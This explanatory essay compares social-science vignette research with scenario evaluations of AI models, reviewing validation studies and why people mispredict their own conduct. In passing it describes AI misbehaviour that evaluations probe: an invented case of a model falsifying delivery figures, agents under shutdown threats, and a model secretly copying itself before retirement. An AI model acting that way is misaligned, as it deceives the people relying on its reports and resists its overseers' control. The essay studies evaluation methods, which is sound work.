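# What vignette research in social science teaches about hypothetical-scenario evaluations of AI

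## What is a vignette study, and how does it resemble a scenario test of an AI model?

A vignette is a short description of an invented situation to which a respondent reacts. Social scientists put vignettes into surveys to learn how people judge something (is this salary fair?) or what they would do (would you hire this applicant?). Because the answers don't affect any real salary or applicant, social scientists have long argued over whether they predict what people actually do. Evaluators of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, now use a similar method called a scenario evaluation. They place a model in an invented situation and infer from its response how it would behave in real use. As with vignettes, the response may not predict real behavior.

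A typical vignette is only a few sentences long. The sociologist Opp, who studied how norms against smoking emerge, had respondents read about a Mr. Müller who stops for a beer at a top-class restaurant. He smokes for most of his visit, although the restaurant prohibits smoking and nobody else there smokes. Edgar Treischl and Tobias Wolbring reprint the text in the review that opens *Vignette Analysis* (2022), edited by Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer.

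### Rossi's factorial survey

A single story reveals little about why respondents judge it as they do. If they disapprove of Mr. Müller, the reason could be the rule, the class of restaurant or the absence of other smokers. In a factorial survey, a type of vignette experiment, the researcher separates these causes by varying several features of the situation independently and randomly assigning the resulting versions to respondents.

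The American sociologist Peter Rossi developed the method. His adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, commenting on Rossi's 1951 dissertation on the social standing of households, suggested showing respondents vignettes of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Guillermina Jasso, a sociologist who later worked on the method with Rossi, gives this account in the abstract of a talk at NYU Shanghai. Rossi's contribution was to combine the control of a factorial experiment with the breadth of a social survey. He and his colleagues published an application in 1974, and a book-length account followed in 1982.

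The family-status example shows how quickly the combinations multiply. Take ten levels of income, 50 occupations for the head of the household, 50 for the spouse, two races and ten family sizes. Crossing every level with every other gives

10 × 50 × 50 × 2 × 10 = 500,000 possible families.

Nobody can rate half a million families, so Rossi proposed that each respondent rate a small random sample and that the researcher pool the answers. In real households income and occupation go together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects a family's standing. In the invented families they vary independently, so the average difference in ratings between richer and poorer families reflects income alone. Because respondents rate only a small fraction of the possible families, the design shows the influence of each feature well but can't show every way one feature changes the influence of another.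 The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey by the research organisation NORC, used vignettes about young families with ten features and 270,000 possible combinations.

The analysis is usually a regression, an equation that splits each rating into the contributions of the features. For a survey about fair pay it might read:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × (woman) + b₂ × (foreign national) + b₃ × (years of experience) + … + error

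The coefficient b₁ is the change in the average rating when the worker is a woman and everything else in the vignette stays the same. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) fitted such equations to the answers that people and eleven language models gave on four factorial surveys. In the survey on wages, one version of Meta's Llama model rated salaries 0.46 points less fair on an eleven-point scale when a woman earned them. The human respondents showed no significant difference. Each person rated up to eight vignettes, and one person's answers resemble each other, so the researchers had to widen their margins of error.

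The method spread slowly at first and then quickly. Treischl and Wolbring, in Verneuer-Emre and colleagues' issue, counted 441 articles with factorial surveys from 1982 to 2018; an earlier review that stopped at 2006 had found 106. Crime and justice was the most common topic until 2006. From 2007 on, health care was the most common, with 68 studies, compared with 43 on crime and justice and 42 on work. In about 45% of the studies, respondents state a behavioral intention, such as whether they would move house or hire someone, and in the rest they make judgments. The difference matters here because only an intention can be checked against a directly corresponding act.

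Marketing researchers use a similar method called the conjoint experiment. Respondents rate or choose between profiles whose attributes the researchers vary at random, such as two laptops that differ in price, weight and battery life. Vignette studies and conjoint experiments have the same basic structure, and much of the difference in name comes from their use in different disciplines.

### Why researchers invent situations

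The first advantage of a vignette study is control. *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016) describes a study of whether Austrians think men and women deserve equal pay for the same job. Most people would have given the socially approved answer to a direct question, so the researchers instead wrote 162 vignettes about employees who varied in gender, education, experience, industry and parental leave. One describes Mr. Lang, a 29-year-old architect with five years' experience and three months of parental leave. Each respondent assigned fair incomes to nine employees, either all men or all women. A respondent who saw only men had no way to guess that the study was about gender, but the researchers could still compare the two groups.

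Changing a sentence is also far easier than changing a workplace, and a survey can reach people who would never come to a university laboratory. Vignettes also let researchers study situations they couldn't ethically create, such as crime, sexual harassment and medical neglect. AI disclosure is a milder example. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) explains that it uses vignettes partly because they can present cases too complicated or unethical to reproduce.

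AI evaluators use scenarios for much the same reasons. A developer wants to know before release whether a model would leak a secret or falsify a record, but can't stage a real leak to find out. The events of most concern may also be so rare in ordinary use that the developer would learn little by waiting for them.

### One case in three forms

One invented case can illustrate the three main kinds of scenario evaluation. A parts supplier has promised a customer that 95% of deliveries will arrive on time. In September the figure is 93%. A language model prepares the monthly report, and it could raise the figure to 95% by relabelling some late deliveries as delays caused by the customer.

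The simplest test is to describe this type of task to the model and ask in what share of such cases it would relabel deliveries to meet the target. The reply is the model's prediction of its own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such predictions with measured behavior. For example, they asked how often a model would give up a correct answer when a user pushed back, then counted how often it did.

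A written scenario with fixed options comes closer to the classic vignette. The model reads a paragraph with the contract, the shortfall and the deadline, and picks one of three actions: send the true figure, relabel and send, or consult the manager. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used this format in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and compared it with survey experiments on human respondents. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a state in a crisis and chooses among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different countries into the same scenario and, in some versions, added sentences saying the state's survival was in danger. These variations produced 9,514 prompts, and each of eight models answered every prompt five times.

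In a simulated workplace, the evaluator doesn't state the choice explicitly. The model receives an instruction to get the September report to the customer by five o'clock. It also has an inbox, a spreadsheet of deliveries, and tools for reading, editing and sending. The 95% clause is in an old email. A scaffold is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Here it carries out each of the model's commands in the simulated office and returns the result, until the model sends the report. The evaluator then checks whether any rows in the spreadsheet changed.

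Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, built such an office around the messaging program Slack. Personal agents staff a project for four employees, and two of the agents find private messages in which their employee refuses to work with a certain colleague. Other agents then press them for reasons. An agent can tell the truth, keep the secret or get its employee the preferred task, but it can't do all three. Much as Rossi would have, the researchers varied the strength of the confidentiality instruction and held the rest of the office constant. Agents running on open-weight models disclosed the private preference in 71% of cases with no such instruction, 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one.

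In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also crossed features, combining five threats to an agent, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of its tools, with seven industries. They ran each model 25 times in each of the 35 resulting jobs. The design resembles a factorial survey but supports weaker conclusions, because each job has its own story and its own opportunity for misconduct, and the researchers did not cross the opportunities with the threats. If a model misbehaves more under one threat than under another, the stories may account for part of the difference.

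Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to short descriptions are poor evidence about agents. They present one case in two forms. In the first, they tell the model that its developer will retire it tomorrow, point out that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it will. In the second, an agent receives the same facts as raw input, scattered among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and no one suggests copying anything. An agent also has to come up with its own actions, deal with their consequences over many steps, and use planning and memory that a single reply doesn't involve. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that how much these differences matter is still an empirical question.

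A direct comparison supports this. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks with tools, and got clearly different value profiles from the same model in the two formats. This is good evidence that the formats are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that the agent format is the accurate one, because the agent tasks were also invented.

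A test in a simulated workplace is also closer to a laboratory experiment than to a questionnaire. A person who answers a vignette only states an intention, whereas a model that edits a spreadsheet has acted, even though its surroundings are invented. The test may therefore predict behavior in deployment better than a stated intention would, but that still depends on the model treating the simulation as it would treat a real office.

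### Rates and effects

Researchers use invented situations to estimate a rate, which is how often a behavior occurs, or an effect, which is how much a feature of the situation changes that rate. Suppose the evaluator runs two versions of the delivery case, only one of which ties the manager's bonus to the target, and later learns what the model did in real use. The figures in this example are invented.

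| Share of reports that the model falsifies | Simulated workplace | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus depends on the target | 30% | 21% |
| No bonus at stake | 10% | 1% |
| Effect of the bonus | +20 points | +20 points |

The test measures the effect of the bonus exactly, but both of its falsification rates are wrong. A supplier can rely on it when deciding whether to keep bonus schemes out of the model's sight. But a supplier that has no bonus scheme and sends 1,000 reports would expect 100 false ones, based on the test, and get 10. Even the effect is right only as a difference in percentage points, because the bonus triples falsification in the test and multiplies it by 21 in real use. The opposite error is also possible. If the test had shown 11% in both versions, it would have matched the real average, provided that the two situations are equally common, but missed the influence of the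 bonus.

Published results mix claims about rates with claims about effects. Jensen and colleagues report that models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation. They also report an effect of the acting country, with seven of the eight models choosing those options most often when they advised North Korea. Blandfort and Pawar score rates and effects separately, using a correlation to show whether a model's predictions rank the conditions correctly and the average error to show whether the predicted rates are too high or too low.

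A rate also means something different for people than for models. In a survey, it is usually the share of people who give an answer, whereas for a model it is the share of repeated runs, so it describes the spread of one system's answers rather than a population. Weeber and colleagues had about 500 people per survey rate eight vignettes each, while they sampled 200 ratings of every vignette from each model for each of two orderings of the answer scale.

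### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. On the escalation prompts of Jensen and colleagues, all five runs of a model agreed only 43% of the time, with the options in a new random order on each run. A single answer is therefore a poor guide to what a model will choose next time. The rate at which the model chooses an option can still be stable. A model that picks one option with a fixed probability of 80% will pick it in all five runs only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but enough runs will give an accurate estimate of the 80%.

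Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers intend. Steiner and colleagues checked theirs by also asking respondents what the invented employees would actually earn, then comparing the gender gap in their answers with the gap in Austrian income records. A scenario evaluation of honesty would lack construct validity if the model wrote a false report because it misread the spreadsheet.

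External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other respondents, settings and versions of the situation. A random sample of Austrians lets a researcher generalise to Austrians, but not to professions that the vignettes left out. A test of an AI model has external validity to the extent that its result also holds with a different scaffold and a different story, which depends heavily on how the evaluator chose the scenarios.

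Behavioral validity is how closely answers about a hypothetical situation match conduct in the real one. Testing it requires a behavioral benchmark, which is a measurement of real conduct to compare with the answers. In the delivery case, the benchmark would come from checking the reports the model sent to real customers, line by line, against the supplier's delivery records.

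## Do answers to vignettes match what people do in the field?

Answers to vignettes sometimes match what people do in the field, more often for effects than for rates. Researchers check this with field replications, in which they find or stage a real situation that closely resembles the vignette and compare what people do in it with what respondents say they would do.

Much published research depends on whether answers to vignettes match behavior. About 200 of the factorial surveys in Treischl and Wolbring's review, *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*, aimed to approximate behavior. Forster and Neugebauer (2024) report in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* that the share of such surveys has risen since 2010. Researchers have used the method to study whether voters discriminate against women who run for office, whether incentives raise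 the uptake of COVID-19 vaccines, and why employers seldom interview people who have been out of work for a long time. Yet Forster and Neugebauer cite only ten earlier studies that compared such answers with actual behavior. Four found large discrepancies, while the other six found better agreement on effects, though not always on rates.

A comparison can also test whether the respondents who say they would act are the ones who later do. A survey can get the overall rate right and still fail this test if as many people wrongly say yes as wrongly say no.

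### Citizenship votes in Switzerland

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Each voter received a leaflet briefly describing the applicant, much like a vignette, then accepted or rejected the application in a secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes as a benchmark in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. Because the researchers knew what information the voters had, they could estimate how much each attribute of an applicant mattered.

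Country of origin had the largest effect on the rejection rate, which was 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the rate by about 3 points, while sex, age and years in the country made almost no difference.

In 2014 the researchers recruited a random sample of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and gave each of them ten tasks with invented applicants. The profiles varied in the seven attributes described in the leaflets: sex, origin, age, years since arrival, education, language skills and integration. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of five formats. The single vignette described one applicant in a paragraph, much as the leaflets did, and the single conjoint listed the same facts in a table, like a CV. The paired vignette and the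 paired conjoint showed two applicants at once, and respondents accepted or rejected each one. The fifth format was a forced-choice version of the paired conjoint, in which respondents had to choose one of the two applicants. The researchers later repeated the forced-choice version with students and staff of a university in Zurich.

| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with the votes' predictions | Respondents who accepted everyone |
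|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | not possible |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | not possible |

The errors are the differences between the survey's and the referendums' estimates of 21 attribute effects. To get the correlations, the researchers predicted how often voters would reject each real applicant, once from the survey effects and once from the referendum effects, and compared the two sets of predictions.

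The average error makes the weaker formats look more accurate than they were. Most of the 21 effects were small in the real votes, so a survey could come close to them by finding no effects at all. The single vignette nearly did that. Its average error was only 4 points, but none of its estimates for origin differed detectably from zero, so a researcher relying on it would have missed the main influence on the votes. The paired conjoint reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, which is better evidence for it than its 2-point average error.

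Hainmueller and colleagues think pairing helped because respondents who could compare two applicants took the task more seriously. A respondent who accepts everyone, whether out of conviction or to finish the survey quickly, shows no effect of any attribute and pulls the average toward zero. When 72% of respondents do this, the other 28% must show a penalty of about 61 points to produce an average penalty of 17 (17 ÷ 0.28). When 56% do it, 39 points are enough (17 ÷ 0.44). Respondents in the paired formats also spent about 60% more time on the tasks, yet they were no more dissatisfied with the survey's length. Respondents were randomly assigned to formats, so the formats must have caused these differences. However, the study wasn't designed to show that effort was the reason, and Hainmueller and colleagues present it as the likely explanation.

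The university sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, but penalties of 10 points for Germans and 8 for Austrians. The students and staff may have accurately described how they would vote, but they were a different population from the people who had voted in the referendums.

Even the paired conjoint, the best format, predicted a rejection rate of 21% for the real applicants, when the actual rate was 37%. The other formats in which respondents could accept or reject freely did no better. Forced choice came closest, but only because it fixes the rate at 50%. So this study, probably the strongest evidence in favor of vignette methods, supports using them only to estimate effects, not rates. It also can't show whether individuals' answers matched their votes, because nobody knows how any one respondent had voted.

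### Employers who were tested first and surveyed afterwards

Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian (2005) compared what employers said with what the same employers had done. They used an audit, a field experiment in which researchers send matched applicants to real employers and record the responses. In Milwaukee, pairs of young men with fictitious résumés applied for entry-level jobs at 350 firms, and one man in each pair had a criminal record. Several months later, interviewers telephoned the same employers and asked how likely they were to hire an applicant with a drug conviction. More than 60% said they were somewhat or very likely to, according to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*. In the audit, employers had called back 17% of white applicants with a record and 5% of black applicants with one.

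The gap in rates is weaker evidence against vignettes than it looks. *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, by Brauer, Day and Hammond, reports that even without a criminal record, only 34% of white applicants and 14% of black applicants in the audit got a callback. The survey asked about hiring and mentioned no competing applicants, whereas the audit counted callbacks. An employer who would willingly hire the man in the vignette may still call someone else when several people apply.

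The results on race are harder to explain away. In the survey, employers who heard about a white applicant were about as likely to say they would hire him as employers who heard about a black applicant. In the audit, white applicants with a criminal record got callbacks more than three times as often as black applicants with one. The survey missed this effect of race, as well as overstating how willing employers were to hire applicants with a record. It could not test the effect of the record because every version of the vignette included one.

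Other researchers most often cite the study for its result on individual employers. Among the 156 employers with usable data from both stages, those who said they would hire an ex-offender were no more likely to have called one back (the correlation was 0.012). But these employers had made only 11 callbacks to applicants with a record. Brauer and colleagues calculated that a study with so few callbacks would have had a 22% to 66% chance of detecting a strong association, depending on how the researchers grouped the survey answers. With the original grouping, the willing employers' callback rate could plausibly have been between 9 percentage points below and 8 points above that of the unwilling ones, and a difference of 8 points would have been a strong association. The data are therefore consistent with a strong relationship between what employers say and what they do, as well as with the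 popular conclusion that there is none.

Forster and Neugebauer ran a much larger test in Germany in 2022. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications for apprenticeships, one to each employer, and varied whether the applicant had a German or a Turkish name and had or had not dropped out of higher education. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to a survey, without mentioning the earlier application. The 480 who completed it (16%) each assessed eight applicants they were told were fictitious. Each profile had a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate adapted from the original application. After rating the candidates one by one, the employers saw all eight on a single page and decided whom to invite.

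| Change in the chance of an invitation | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish instead of German name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Some higher education without a degree, instead of none | +2.8 points | −5.0 points |

The survey showed none of the ethnic discrimination found in the field. It also showed a penalty for dropping out, while the field estimate of +2.8 points was indistinguishable from zero. In both cases, the difference between survey and field was too large to be explained by chance. The survey did no better on education than on ethnicity, although Forster and Neugebauer had expected it to, since employers may openly prefer one educational history to another, while ethnic discrimination is illegal. The effect of the name was also no closer to the field result among respondents who scored low on a scale of socially desirable answering, took more time, or said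 they answered surveys carefully.

But the overall invitation rates were similar, at 54% of applicants in the field and 59% in the survey. The comparison is rough, because the survey also included applicants with a lower school certificate, whom employers invited less often. Still, the result is nearly the reverse of the Swiss one, and it shows that a plausible overall rate doesn't guarantee that the effects behind it are right.

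### A scholarship email sent to the wrong student

In both hiring studies, some employers never answered the survey, so the employers who did were not quite the same group as those whose behavior was observed. Petzold and Wolbring, in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* (2019), avoided this problem by randomly assigning people either to face a real situation or to predict what they would do in it. They recruited 280 students at the University of Mannheim for a general survey. Half of them later received an email evidently meant for someone else. It told a student with a German or an Arabic name that a foundation had awarded him a scholarship, which he had to accept within a month. The other half saw a picture of the same email and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to alert the sender to the mistake.

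Of the students who saw the picture, 66.5% said they would definitely alert the sender, while 37.9% of those who got the email did so. The two groups responded more similarly to changes in the email's details. When the email mentioned a full scholarship of €897 a month instead of €100 a month for books, the share of students who replied to it rose by about 20 percentage points, and stated willingness rose too. The recipient's name had no detectable effect in either group.

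The agreement on the name's effect is weak evidence, though, because 140 people are too few to detect moderate discrimination. The published figures imply a margin of error from roughly 22 points against the Arabic names to 13 points in their favor. Petzold and Wolbring acknowledge that their study was also too small to show whether the size of the effect differed between the two groups. The evidence for the gap in rates is much stronger.

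### Lawsuits, data donations and medical care

*Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data* (Whiting and Ma 2020) surveyed 1,897 residents of three provinces about land disputes in rural China, asking about both hypothetical disputes and what people had done in real ones. The vignettes overstated how often people take legal action, particularly costly steps such as petitioning the government or going to court. The two sets of answers also gave significantly different results on whether political connections and legal knowledge make people more likely to act. The real-world benchmark is imperfect because it relies on people's accounts of their past conduct, and those who have been through a land dispute may differ from those who only imagine one.

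In a Hungarian study, *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025), members of an online panel rated how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Nine months later, 769 of them received a real request. About 62% consented and 21% donated their data. Stated willingness predicted donation only moderately (a correlation of 0.28). Of those who had given the highest rating, 35% donated, compared with 8% of those who had given the lowest.

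Different characteristics also predicted stated willingness and actual donation. People who scored high on openness, a personality trait, said they were more willing to donate but were no more likely to do it. Education made no difference to stated willingness, but fewer than 10% of the least educated donated, compared with more than 30% of university graduates. Donating meant downloading files from Facebook and Google and uploading them again, which may have been harder for some people than they had imagined. Kmetty and Stefkovics compared respondents in this way, but they did not test whether the features they varied in the vignettes, such as the size of the payment, had the same effects on real donations.

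Medicine has an unusually good benchmark in the standardized patient, an actor trained to present the same case to different doctors. John Peabody and colleagues used such actors to test two cheaper measures of the quality of care in an outpatient clinic: doctors' answers to written vignettes and their patients' charts. *Vignette Research Methodology* reports that the vignettes came closer than the charts to what the doctors did with the actors. The study tested a rate, namely how much of the right care doctors provide. Charts are a modest standard to beat, because they contain only what the doctor wrote down.

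Later research is less favorable to vignettes. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* cites growing evidence that doctors do less with real patients than they say they would in a vignette, which health researchers call the know-do gap, and concludes that vignettes measure knowledge better than practice. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, actors presented symptoms of diabetes in 97 consultations at clinics in rural China. The clinicians completed an average of only 5 of the 29 recommended questions and examinations. A written case with a correct answer shows what a doctor can do, but may not show what the doctor usually does. AI evaluators face the same problem when they want to learn what a model tends to do.

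| Study | Rates | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Hainmueller and colleagues | Wrong: 21% rejected in the survey, 37% in the votes | Good match in the best format |
| Pager and Quillian | Over 60% willing to hire; 17% and 5% called back | Survey missed the effect of race |
| Petzold and Wolbring | Wrong: 66.5% stated, 37.9% acted | Similar, with wide margins of error |
| Whiting and Ma | Overstated, most for costly actions | Different |
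| Forster and Neugebauer | Close: 59% in the survey, 54% in the field | Did not match |
| Kmetty and Stefkovics | Not directly comparable | Not tested |
| Peabody and colleagues | Closer than patients' charts | Not tested |

### Do the failures come from poor comparisons?

A defender of vignettes can argue that many of these studies compared two different things. According to Petzold and Wolbring, a fair test keeps the people, the situation and the varied features the same in both parts and changes only the outcome measured, which is a stated intention in one part and an act in the other. By that standard, Pager and Quillian's study doesn't support much of what people conclude from it, because its survey and audit measured different decisions.

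It is less convincing for the misdirected email study, which randomly assigned students to act or predict and showed both groups the same message. Some of the emails may have gone to spam, which would lower the real reply rate. But spam alone would explain the gap only if about 43% of the students missed the message (1 − 37.9 ÷ 66.5). The answer scales also differed, since students could only reply or not reply to the real email. However, the 66.5% counts only the highest rating as a yes, which already brings the survey result closer to the real rate.

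The sharpest dispute concerns the German hiring study. Forster and Neugebauer anticipated several objections and reran their analysis to address them. They limited the field data to employers who had also answered the survey, and the survey data to people who made hiring decisions alone. They looked only at the first profile each employer saw, in case later ones had revealed the study's purpose. They kept only recruiters who found the applicants typical, and only profiles whose grades and social background matched those in the field. They also tried other ways of coding the answers. None of these changes brought the survey results closer to the field results.

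Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, rejects the claim that the survey and field experiments were nearly identical. The abstract in Sociological Science lists five differences. The survey used different names, different photographs and different levels for three of the varied features. It also differed in details that were meant to stay fixed, such as the applicants' stories about moving, and in its setting, including how anonymous the employers were. The objection about names is fair, because Zeynep Yilmaz applied for real jobs while Ayse Sahin appeared in the survey, and nobody had checked that employers would react to the two names in the same way. Forster and Neugebauer (2025) replied to the criticism in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*.

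Pickett's objection is also a problem for people who use vignettes. If a change of names and photographs can make a 7-point effect disappear, then an ordinary factorial survey, with a few sentences about a generic applicant, has little chance of matching real hiring. Researchers who want to predict behavior rarely match their materials to the real situation as closely as Forster and Neugebauer did. Some differences are also built into the method, because respondents know that they are in a study and that nobody will turn up for the interview. A researcher can't change that without turning the survey into a field experiment. The objection does weaken the conclusion that factorial surveys are unsuited to studying hiring, which is a broad claim to base on one comparison, but it does not show that they are suited to it.

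The comparison is difficult partly because fair benchmarks for human behavior are scarce. Researchers can often see what people chose, but they seldom know what information those people had or which part of it mattered. The Swiss leaflets were a rare exception. Researchers can solve this problem by staging the situation, but that means deceiving people who never agreed to take part. Forster and Neugebauer applied only once to each firm to limit the burden and the risk of discovery, so they got one yes-or-no response from each employer, compared with eight responses in the survey. Asking people about their past is easier, but it replaces one kind of self-report with another.

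### Which design features go with a good match?

In Switzerland the results were best when respondents compared two applicants in a table and came from the population that had voted. The single vignette gave the poorest predictions of any format in the main sample, even though it looked most like the leaflet voters had received. This is a reason for caution about scenario evaluations of AI too, where developers may take a realistic-looking inbox as a sign that the model will behave as it would in real use.

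These features do not guarantee a match. The German hiring study had most of them, yet its effects did not match those in the field. Nearly all its respondents took part in real hiring decisions, they saw the candidates together before choosing, and the profiles looked like real applications.

A second proposal is that whether answers match conduct depends on the behavior being studied. Petzold and Wolbring sorted earlier studies by how closely the two matched. Survey and conduct agreed for citizenship votes, choosing a home and buying a used car. They differed widely for keeping found property, hiring ex-offenders and helping clients set up anonymous companies. Other studies fell in between, with similar effects but different rates, such as those on behavior at traffic lights, returning lost letters and ethnic discrimination in shared student flats. Petzold and Wolbring conclude that vignettes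 work when a situation involves few social norms, or when following the norm demands little of people in real life. Vignettes fail when the approved answer is easy to give but hard to act on.

The part about norms is shaky. Petzold and Wolbring count the Swiss votes among topics with few normative expectations, but Hainmueller and colleagues considered them a hard test because the subject was so sensitive. The Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin, and right-wing parties had campaigned against "mass naturalizations". Once a study's outcome is known, it is easy to find a reason why its topic was or wasn't sensitive. Forster and Neugebauer tested the idea in advance, by varying a sensitive and a less sensitive feature of the same applicants, and found no support for it.

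There is more evidence for the explanation that acting often takes more effort than answering. Ticking a box in a secret ballot takes no more effort than ticking one in a survey, but suing a local government or uploading years of personal data takes a great deal, and Whiting and Ma found that people overstated most for the most demanding actions. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that effort may also explain their result, since a job interview takes up a firm's time. But the survey should then have produced far more invitations than real hiring, and it produced only slightly more. It is also unclear why the time an interview takes would make a Turkish name matter in real hiring but not in a survey.

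The pattern is therefore a plausible guess from about a dozen studies, which differ in topic, country, format and benchmark all at once. Petzold and Wolbring advise researchers to disregard stated rates and rely on the direction and relative size of effects. The evidence mostly supports them on rates. Their advice on effects would have worked well in Switzerland but badly in the German labor market. None of these studies randomly varied how much acting demanded of people, which would be the most direct way to find out why the results differed.

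## Why do people mispredict their own conduct?

Field comparisons can show a gap between what people say they would do and what they do, but they rarely show its cause. Psychologists have looked for causes in the laboratory, where they can change one part of a situation at a time. Their experiments support four explanations: people want to look good; reading a description doesn't bring the consequences or feelings of the real event; the description omits some details and draws attention to others; and people hold mistaken beliefs about themselves. The explanation matters in practice because anonymity may help when respondents are hiding something, but not when they are sincerely wrong.

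### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

In the early 1930s, when anti-Chinese prejudice was widespread, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled across the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same businesses and asked whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said they would not.

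The study has serious flaws. Nearly half the businesses never answered the letter, and whoever did answer may not have been the person who met the couple at the desk. The couple were also traveling with a white American, but the letter mentioned no companion and asked about a whole category of people.

In the 1970s, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein generalized from this last flaw. They argued that an attitude predicts an act well only if the question matches the act in four respects: the action, its target, the setting and the time. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) later found that women's attitude to birth control in general had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether they used the pill over the next two years, while their attitude to using the pill during those two years had a correlation of 0.57.

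Dockery and Bedeian argue in *Attitudes versus actions* (1989) that people commonly misread LaPiere's result. If an attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, the hotel keepers showed their true attitude by how they treated guests at the desk, and the questionnaire failed to measure it.

A well-matched question narrows the gap between predicted and actual conduct but doesn't close it. In Petzold and Wolbring's study of the misdirected email, the gap was still almost 30 percentage points.

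### Wanting to look good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. Survey researchers test for it by giving respondents less reason to make themselves look good and checking whether their answers change.

The simplest method is to ask about other people, for example how likely a typical employer is to reject an applicant with a foreign name. The researcher hopes that respondents will draw on their own inclinations without having to admit to them. But an employer may sincerely think that other employers are more prejudiced than they are, in which case the answer is poor evidence of the respondent's own inclinations.

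In the bogus pipeline, a method Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced in 1971, the researcher attaches electrodes to respondents and deceives them into believing that a machine can detect their true attitudes. Respondents who believe this have nothing to gain by lying. When Sigall and Richard Page tried the method, white American students described Black Americans less favorably with the electrodes attached than without them.

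A list experiment protects respondents by never asking them about the sensitive item on its own. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 1,000 employers into two groups of 500. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I have hired a relative of an employee", and reports only how many are true. The second group sees the same three plus a fourth: "I have rejected an applicant because of a foreign name." With invented figures, the calculation is:

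average count with four statements − average count with three = 1.84 − 1.62 = 0.22

Random assignment makes the groups alike on the three harmless statements, apart from chance, so the difference between the groups must come from the fourth. About 22% of the employers have rejected someone because of a name, though we can't tell which ones. If only 6% admit it when asked directly, the direct question understates the rate by roughly 16 percentage points because of social desirability bias.

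This protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual counts typically differ from the average by 0.8, the margin of error is about 10 points, compared with less than 2 points when all 1,000 are asked directly. The protection also fails when all four statements apply to an employer, because a count of four reveals that they do.

Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias was typically smaller than 10 points, and close to zero on some subjects. The wish to please the researcher therefore seems too weak to explain a gap of 30 points by itself. But those experiments mostly asked about opinions and past acts, which respondents already know. Neither a list nor an electrode can reveal what respondents don't know, so someone who sincerely expects to object to a racist remark will say so under any of these methods.

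### Costs and feelings that are missing from the description

Kerry Kawakami and colleagues (2009) staged such a remark. None of the participants were Black. Each waited in a room with two actors posing as participants, one Black and one white. The Black actor got up to fetch a phone and lightly bumped the white actor's knee on the way out. In some sessions the white actor then made a racist comment, which in the harshest version included a slur. Afterwards the participant filled in a mood questionnaire and chose one of the two as a partner for the next task. Other participants only learned about the scene and predicted how they would react.

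People asked to predict their reaction to a racist comment expected to be very upset, but those who were in the room when it was made reported little distress. Only 17% of the predictors said they would choose the white actor after the comment, while 63% of those who heard it did. The predictors were probably wrong about how they would feel. Social desirability is an unlikely explanation for the difference in mood, because people in the room could easily and privately condemn the remark on the questionnaire, and most didn't.

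In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues studied temptation instead of indignation. They gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, participants could pay up to £1 to protect a stranger from a painful electric shock. The more they paid, the weaker the shock, and £1 prevented it. Participants had met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock and watched the stranger's hand on what they believed was a live video. A random draw at the end could multiply the money they kept by up to ten. Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do.

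The readers would have kept an average of £1.53, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Every participant in the real version kept something, compared with 7% of the readers. The video was a recording, but the researchers excluded four people who strongly doubted it. The 15 who believed it most firmly still kept an average of £11.75.

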